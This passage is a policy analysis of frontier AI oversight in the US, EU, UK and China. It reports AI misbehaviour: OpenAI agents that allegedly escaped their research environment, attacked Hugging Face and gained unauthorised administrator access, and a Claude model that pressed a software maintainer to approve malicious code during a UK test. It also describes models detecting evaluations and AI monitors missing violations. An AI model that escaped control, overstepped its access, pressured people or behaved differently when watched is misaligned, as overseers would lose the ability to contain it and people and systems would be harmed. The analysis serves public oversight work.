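VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to attack top models the way a determined adversary would. If he is right, the government has much of the expertise needed to apply a capability trigger, but few people outside the agency can check how officials use it. A company that hasn't seen the standard cannot design a model to meet it or tell whether its rivals face the same one.

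Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government announced that it had blocked a model for finding a particular flaw, hostile states would know where to look. But officials could keep the flaw secret and still publish how many models they had held back, for how long and under which law. Federal judges already review applications for foreign intelligence surveillance in secret, and a similar court could hear a company's appeal.

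### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for at companies training and deploying frontier models:

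1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

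The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. For some of them, the outside audit goes well beyond their earlier promises. METR had found no conditions for halting development in xAI's safety policy and no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's.

But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the board, so the government may never learn what they find. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Under the four layers, each company also decides which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them.

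Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the accord is most likely to have legal force indirectly, through state lawsuits against companies that mislead customers by falsely claiming to follow the four layers. California is already suing OpenAI over its safety assurances.

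### Which state offices get the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, and the attorney general can sue violators. New York's reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027 in both New York and Illinois.

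Dividing the work like this could be a problem in an emergency, because the office that hears about an incident cannot sue and may hear about it before the lawyers who can. Testing a model also takes different expertise from either job. A state could get that expertise from outside auditors, as Illinois plans to from 2028, or from CAISI, if the centre shared its results.

### California's suit against OpenAI

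In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a series of cyberattacks by its experimental agents. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents reached the public internet from OpenAI's research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

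Other agents allegedly got into foreign government databases holding health information, and into OpenAI's own critical systems with administrator-level access. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The suit relies on California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, which long predate frontier AI, rather than on a capability threshold. The state can use the business practices law to argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, and the nuisance law to argue that the tests endangered the public regardless of what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 may have been little help, since McCandlish of Anthropic said the law's compute threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

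This case gives supporters of existing law a fair argument, because California could sue without a new statute and an injunction could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. But the state sued about four months after the attack, and a nuisance claim is much easier to bring once somebody has been harmed. The same laws would be hard to use against a company whose model could help make a weapon but had not yet done so.

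The case also shows how little a state can learn from a company that resists. Bonta's office says that in response to its subpoenas, which are legal demands for information, it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the charge as stonewalling. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, a substantial team for one case but one that would be too small if several companies resisted at once.

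If the court makes OpenAI hand over full records of the 80 incidents, other states will have a model for getting information without new laws. Legislators will have a strong argument for requiring detailed reports in advance if the company can withhold most of the records for years.

### Two federal proposals

In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, model weight security and the risks of internal use. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

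In exchange, the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum.

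Three years is a long time to keep a revenue-based rule unchanged. If training costs fell sixfold a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate for computation, a capability that required a $100 million training run at the start would require one costing less than $500,000 at the end. Small companies could then afford it, but states would have been unable to extend their development laws to those companies.

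Under the draft, developers would describe the thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework instead calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, which is closer to what a capability trigger needs. But the framework is a set of principles, so someone would still have to set the thresholds, name the tester and decide what happens to a model that fails.

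The Obernolte–Trahan draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which still called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December. Bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to start again in the Congress elected in November. Trump will still be able to veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

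### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Encryption keeps bank transfers and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. During 2026, AI companies found that their unreleased models were getting better at such problems much faster than expected. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about this in private conversations that summer.

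The administration then asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a more specific account, in which the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA later disputed this request.

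On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack was not practical. On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Those disclosures concerned a separate set of weaknesses, in encryption that people already use, but many readers connected the NSA's instruction to Anthropic's attack.

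That same day, the NSA and two other government offices said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, in an advisory reproduced by Tsai (2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If a document has to stay secret for ten years and somebody breaks its encryption in five, the owner needed to act before anyone could break it.

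Officials still explained this badly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, posted one statement late on 3 December. It named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, and that people who knew more were apparently sworn to secrecy. Rumours spread and cryptocurrency prices plunged. By 5 December a US official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that people did not need to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

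On that day, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of Trump's "SI Force" on super intelligence, responded by reminding companies of their promises in the accord.

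### Which steps the law required

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes two binding rules relevant to the response. Both were in place before the December warning and apply to the government's own agencies and suppliers, while the AI companies acted voluntarily.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tell the government about their progress | Goodwill |
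| Companies pause or narrow their research | A reported request, with unclear compliance |
| Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to the findings and withhold their methods | Goodwill |
| New national security purchases use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January 2027 | Binding purchasing rule |
| Federal agencies finish the move by 2030, instead of 2035 | Executive order |
| Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 | Goodwill |

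The companies may be acting on more than goodwill. In June, the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks. After that, a company has good reason to fear consequences if it refuses a request from the NSA. It also has commercial reasons to protect the encryption its own business depends on.

Voluntary disclosure worked well here because the government needed only one company to speak up. If each of three companies independently has an 80% chance of reporting such a discovery, the government will hear from at least one of them 99% of the time. But a pause protects the secret only if every company takes part. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing, all three will pause only 51% of the time.

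A capability trigger could have required companies to report any model that finds a new weakness in widely used encryption, limit who can use it and wait for a named agency to decide what to tell the public. This rule would be easier to write than a weapons threshold, since cryptographers can check a mathematical attack without waiting for anyone to use it. It would also have to cover unreleased models. California's incident reports would probably not have helped, because they don't cover discoveries that have injured nobody.

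VandeHei calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking", which seems fair for the work done in private. Officials learned of the danger early and began moving defenders to safer systems before any known attack. But they had months to agree on a public message, and three days after the first warning they were still trying to calm people. NIST, the NSA and the companies could rehearse the next announcement together, including who names the affected systems and when.

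### How the United States does on the five capacities

| Capacity | Federal government | States | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed information | Good access to some unreleased models, but only by consent | California receives reports and can issue subpoenas, though it says OpenAI withheld most of what it asked for | A federal duty to report dangerous capabilities during internal use |
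| Expert testers | Strong at the NSA, thin at CAISI | Outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | A larger CAISI with a permanent director and published results |
| Setting and updating thresholds | Companies helped set the threshold for voluntary review | Laws set compute and revenue thresholds, while developers choose their own capability thresholds | Capability thresholds that a public body sets and can revise |
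| Power to order a halt | Export controls, plus reported pressure behind closed doors | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | A law stating the grounds for a halt, with a fast appeal |
| Rehearsed emergency plan | The SI Force can coordinate agencies, but December's public warnings were muddled | California's emergency office receives incident reports | A joint exercise with companies, including the announcement to the public |

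## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have built, and what governments have agreed together

American officials learn about unreleased models mostly because companies choose to tell them. The European Union can now demand that kind of information and fine a company that withholds it. Britain has experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to give them access to their models. China requires chatbots to pass an assessment before public release, but the assessment mostly concerns content and reliability. None of the three has all five capacities that a capability trigger needs, and agreements between governments have not supplied the missing ones.

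### What the EU's AI Office can order

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the office could only deal with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site, the office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

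The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, wherever it is headquartered. For a developer with $50 billion in sales, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, a power California lacks in its dispute with OpenAI.

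Because of the Act's duty to notify, the office should also learn about the most advanced models before developers finish them. On paper, the EU does well on information and on the power to order a halt, but in practice the office prefers to talk with developers. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and told developers that in one important way nothing would change in August. WSGR Data Advisor expects the office to use its formal powers where the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

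Starting this way is defensible because a company that expects a conversation may volunteer a worrying test result that it would hide from a prosecutor. But outsiders cannot see what the office asked for or accepted, and a developer that has talked its way out of one problem may expect to do so again.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under another law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images from X's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In that case the harm was already visible to anyone. A capability trigger would require the office to act against a popular product because of a test result, before anyone had been harmed, which will take more confidence in its own experts.

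When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Only some work on dangerous capabilities, since the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would help if it had too few experts of its own.

A power to withdraw or recall a model also does little if a company uses the model only in its own research, because the model isn't on the European market. The duty to notify still helps, because the office can at least ask what the company is doing with the model.

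### What developers promise under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

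The code covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must write a framework that sorts risks into tiers according to what a model can measurably do. At least one tier must describe capabilities that current models don't have. The developer must also estimate when its future models might pass the tiers already reached, so that officials can prepare. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules.

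This forecast partly makes up for test results that arrive only after training, but a single date would be misleading. If a tier starts at 40-hour tasks and a company's best model manages 10-hour tasks, the horizon has to double twice. That takes 8 months if each doubling takes 4 months, and 24 months if each takes 12. A government that planned around the midpoint, 16 months, would be 8 months late in the fast case. The AI Office could ask for both the fast and central estimates, and the growth rate behind each.

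Between full evaluations, developers run lighter tests at "trigger points" they set in advance, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when more users get access. The code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing.

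Developers define their own tiers, as they do the thresholds in California's law, so two companies could place equally dangerous models in different tiers. Under the EU's rules, however, the AI Office can examine a model and require better safeguards if it thinks the company has set a tier too high. Of the rules in force in these places, the EU's come closest to a capability trigger enforced by a regulator, provided the office is willing to overrule a developer.

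### Britain's testers

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says this work covered cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. These subjects cover most of the dangers for which anyone has proposed a threshold.

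The institute says it has "priority access to top models", which companies grant by agreement, and it tests some of them before release. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. In that test, a Claude model pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

The AI Security Institute then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how staff design them. The institute could not resume most of its evaluations until around 1 October. If a law had relied on this one body to measure hacking ability, new models would have gone unmeasured for weeks. A capability trigger therefore needs either a second tester or a rule that holds models back while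 the first is unable to test.

The Associated Press comparison of the American and British institutes implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. That would pay for 320 people, compared with 40 at CAISI, if the institute spent nothing on computing and each employee cost $250,000, as assumed earlier for the American centre. The institute's website lists more than 30 technical staff, but that figure appears to date from its early days. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which doesn't give the institute's share.

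### Why AI is getting harder to monitor

On 2 December 2026 the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether people can still catch AI agents that misbehave. Developers often have a second AI model review what an agent does, what it writes while reasoning, or both, and block harmful actions. The institute had warned in May that this oversight was likely to erode, and has since tracked the properties it depends on while testing models before release. The study concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

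One difficulty is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. The institute's article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs.

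Faisal also relays that Astra, when used as a reviewer, missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. Perhaps a plausible explanation from the agent makes a bad action look acceptable. Whatever the cause, giving a monitor more to read does not guarantee that it will catch more. A second review by the same model might not help much either. At the 19% miss rate, two reviews would miss only about 4% of violations if their errors were independent, but two copies of one model are likely to miss the same violations.

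This matters for the "then" in an if-then rule because many of the safeguards that companies promise at a threshold consist partly of monitoring. If a monitor stopped 95% of an older model's harmful actions but stops only 80% of a newer model's, four times as many get through, even though the company is running the safeguard it promised. A law should therefore require developers to have monitors and to test them against each new model.

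Three days before the study came out, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared on the government's website the next day. According to Faisal, the directors warned that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developer intends. They also cited companies' figures on their own use of AI. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

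De Zoete and Burnikell thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The British government could learn this from its own testers instead of relying on the companies, and the public learned it a day later. By contrast, CAISI no longer publishes such findings.

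### Principles before a bill

No British law obliges a frontier developer to give the institute a model or act on the institute's findings, so Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. If the testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, they could tell the company and warn ministers, but they couldn't order the company to delay the model's release.

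Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He publicly argues for an agreement on the grounds that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). He presents Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

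That explains why Burnham wants an agreement, but it is a weaker explanation of why a bill should wait for one. A plausible reason for waiting is that most frontier developers are American, so Parliament could restrict what they sell in Britain but not what they train in California. Ministers may also worry that companies would share less with the institute if its findings could lead to penalties, or that Britain would look less neutral as a broker if it had its own strict law.

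These are fair reasons to delay detailed safeguards, which Parliament might have to rewrite after an international deal, but weak reasons to delay a short bill giving the institute a right to test frontier models before release or heavy internal use. Such a right is unlikely to conflict with an international standard, and companies that already cooperate would have little extra to do. If a developer refused to let the institute test a model, there would no longer be a good case for waiting.

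Britain has done more to deal with emergencies, though mainly cyberattacks. In November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could settle in advance who decides what to do if a developer reports a dangerous model.

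### The tests a Chinese model has to pass

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required companies to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable.

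China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, from April 2025, sets out what a developer must do before releasing a model. The developer first provides documents on its training data, the people who labelled the data and its plans for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 kinds of risk, with numerical pass marks. Neither the EU nor the UK makes a developer pass a government-specified test before releasing a general-purpose model. Chinese officials could use this existing procedure if they wanted to hold back a dangerous model.

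The 31 risks concern matters such as content, commercial fairness and individual rights, so a model could pass every test and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. Regulators had considered going further in a February 2024 draft, which told developers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so they would not cover a company that used a powerful model only in its own research.

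China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control of AI. It grades risks by where people use a system, at what scale, and how intelligent the system is. Regulators could base a capability threshold on the level of intelligence, but the framework isn't binding.

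China also has people who can run the tests. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute examined 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Qwen and rated two high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to the uplift that Western testers try to measure. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a set of tests for frontier risks, along with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

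Chinese companies have been less forthcoming. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published the safety frameworks they promised. A survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI found that only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't released the results. Chinese regulators may have more information than the public, but outsiders can't verify this.

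Chinese regulators can act quickly on a risk from autonomous behaviour, before it has caused a disaster. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency response team warned in March that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete emails or production data, and central regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies. This is easier than stopping a private developer, since the state was partly giving instructions to its own organisations.

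### Adding thresholds to China's emergency plans

China treats AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide the handling of incidents into the same four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

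Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose using capability thresholds for the first two phases. Regulators would add two conditions to the existing registration process. A developer would have to keep a frontier safety policy that names several dangerous capabilities beyond those of its current model and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches each one. The model would also have to undergo catastrophic-risk tests, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, before release. Regulators could let developers choose the thresholds, as California does, or set official thresholds and prescribe the safeguards for them.

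They compare testing AI models to China's earthquake monitoring, which warns people before the worst shaking arrives. Regular tests would show when a model was approaching a threshold, and the developer would already know what to do. If something still went wrong, investigators would have a record of which capabilities had appeared and when.

The proposal has a practical advantage over starting from nothing, because the standards committee could issue a new standard while the government is still drafting AI legislation. No new agency would have to establish its authority to delay a release. The proposal would also answer the common American objection that Chinese companies would face no similar safety rules.

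Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds work only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure, that companies that audit themselves may report too little, and that government-run systems can become rigid. They also say the policies would do little for the last two phases, when officials contain an emergency and recover from it. For those phases, they suggest measures such as restricting access to a dangerous model, arranging with owners of computing hardware to cut off an escaped model, and running regular exercises based on past incidents.

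Registration also comes too late for a model that the company already uses for research internally, or for one whose weights are public, as is the case for many leading Chinese models. The tests would have to happen before the company starts using the model this way or releases its weights. A binding standard that includes even one test for weapons advice would be good evidence that Beijing intends to use its checkpoint in this way. If the next version of the standard adds only more content rules, the inclusion of AI in the emergency plan will be less significant than it seems.

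### What became of the shared thresholds

In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI and contained no thresholds. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.

Governments have since moved closer to agreement on which dangers to watch. Zhang and colleagues find that the EU's code, California's SB 53 and China's framework all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But they have no common threshold for when any of these risks becomes intolerable. Even the compute thresholds in Europe and the American states differ by a factor of ten, although compute is much easier to measure than the risk of a biological attack.

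Shared tests would be a more realistic aim than shared thresholds. A trial might find that a model raises novices' success at the hard steps of making a weapon by 8 percentage points. A country with a limit of 5 points would demand safeguards and one with a limit of 10 would wait, but both could rely on the same trial. They would argue about how much risk to accept, which is a political question, without also arguing about what the model can do.

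The world's AI institutes are better suited to this work than a summit. In November 2024 ten of them, or equivalent government bodies, formed an international network that includes the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. Members have run joint tests to compare their methods. Britain has also made separate arrangements, including a research agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. These links could provide the second tester that a fair trigger requires. But they give no member a right of access to a company's model, so a developer could refuse all the institutes.

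### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, set up their own dialogue in September 2026, after a state visit by Xi to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, and have agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

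Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

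An incident channel is useful even between governments that agree on little else. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A call within the hour could prevent a dangerous response. It would also disclose little, since the other side would soon notice the incident anyway.

Using the same channel for a crossed threshold would be much harder. A government that reported a model able to break into almost any network would be telling its rival that it had a new weapon worth stealing. The December discoveries in cryptography are an example. American officials reportedly wanted the research to slow down, partly because they feared Chinese theft. So the two governments should start with incidents that have already crossed a border. They could agree in writing on a few examples, name the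 officials who will answer, and practise with an invented case. Otherwise, each side will have to decide during a crisis whether an event is serious enough to report.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, for 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under it, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

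The second and third guardrails would help with two of the five capacities, information and expert testing. The draft principles don't set a level of capability at which a duty begins or give any government the power to order a halt. Burnham's central demand, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, is easy to support because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular measurement. China and the United States have already endorsed something like it.

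The AI Security Institute may supply the detail in the proposed standards it is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A good standard would include a way to tell that people are losing control. The institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day Burnham announced the plan, describes full recursive self-improvement as the extreme case, but notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Governments would need a warning well before that changed.

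One possible trigger, based on the figures in the institute's letter, is the share of a developer's research that AI leads. Developers could report this share, and reaching 50% could start a duty to notify governments and admit outside testers. Anthropic's share rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that pace it would pass 50% in early 2027, soon after the start of Britain's G20 presidency. The share could rise faster or slower, and companies would first need a common definition of research that AI "leads". Still, the possibility of passing 50% so early in the presidency is a reason for the G20 to agree on reporting first and leave harder questions for later in the year.

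The G20 normally decides by consensus, so any member can weaken the text of a compact, and members without a frontier developer have little to lose by asking for concessions on something else. Britain could avoid some of this by letting willing countries adopt a stricter annex on testing. The United States and China matter most for such an annex, because a standard that neither applies would cover few frontier models.

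### European powers and British expertise

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. British testers with early access might find this out in ten days. They could then ask the company to delay the release, but it could refuse. The EU's AI Office could demand documents and access to the model, but it might not know what to look for, and its power to have a model withdrawn is most useful once the model is on sale. If the developer was Chinese, the registration process could stop the release in China, but the standard tests wouldn't have revealed the danger.

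Britain and the EU could each make up for much of what the other lacks. EU law already lets the Commission bring in independent experts, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise. British specialists could help design or repeat the office's tests, and the office could require access when a company had refused Britain. This would be cheaper than building a second institute in Brussels, and faster, since experienced testers are hard to hire.

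The drawback is that companies might share less with the British institute if its findings could lead to a European fine of 3% of worldwide revenue. They give it access partly because it cannot punish them. The two sides could start with tests that the Commission has ordered under its own powers, and keep results from Britain's voluntary testing separate unless they show an immediate danger. If companies still cut the institute's access, Parliament would have to give it a legal right to that access. The usual argument for keeping testers and enforcers apart would look much weaker if access stayed the same.

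The table compares the three on the five capacities, together with what governments have agreed jointly.

| Capacity | European Union | United Kingdom | China | Joint agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed information | Developers must notify the Commission, report incidents and answer requests | Early access to models by consent | Registration and documents before public release, with little on internal use | US–China channel for incidents; reporting proposed in the Manchester Compact |
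| Expert testers | AI Office staff, with outside experts if needed | The strongest point, despite a pause in some cyber tests | Capable state-backed institutes that publish some results | Network of institutes, without China |
| Setting and updating thresholds | The Commission can update the compute figure, while developers define capability tiers | No legal thresholds | Pass marks for 31 risks, and a proposal to add dangerous capabilities | Seoul promise of shared thresholds, not carried out |
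| Power to order a halt | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, with large fines | No power specific to frontier models | Can refuse registration and restrict use by state bodies | None |
| Rehearsed emergency plan | Incident deadlines for developers, but officials' own response is less clear | Cabinet committee and stronger cyber rules | National plan and four-phase guidelines, without capability thresholds | A channel that still needs agreed examples and practice |
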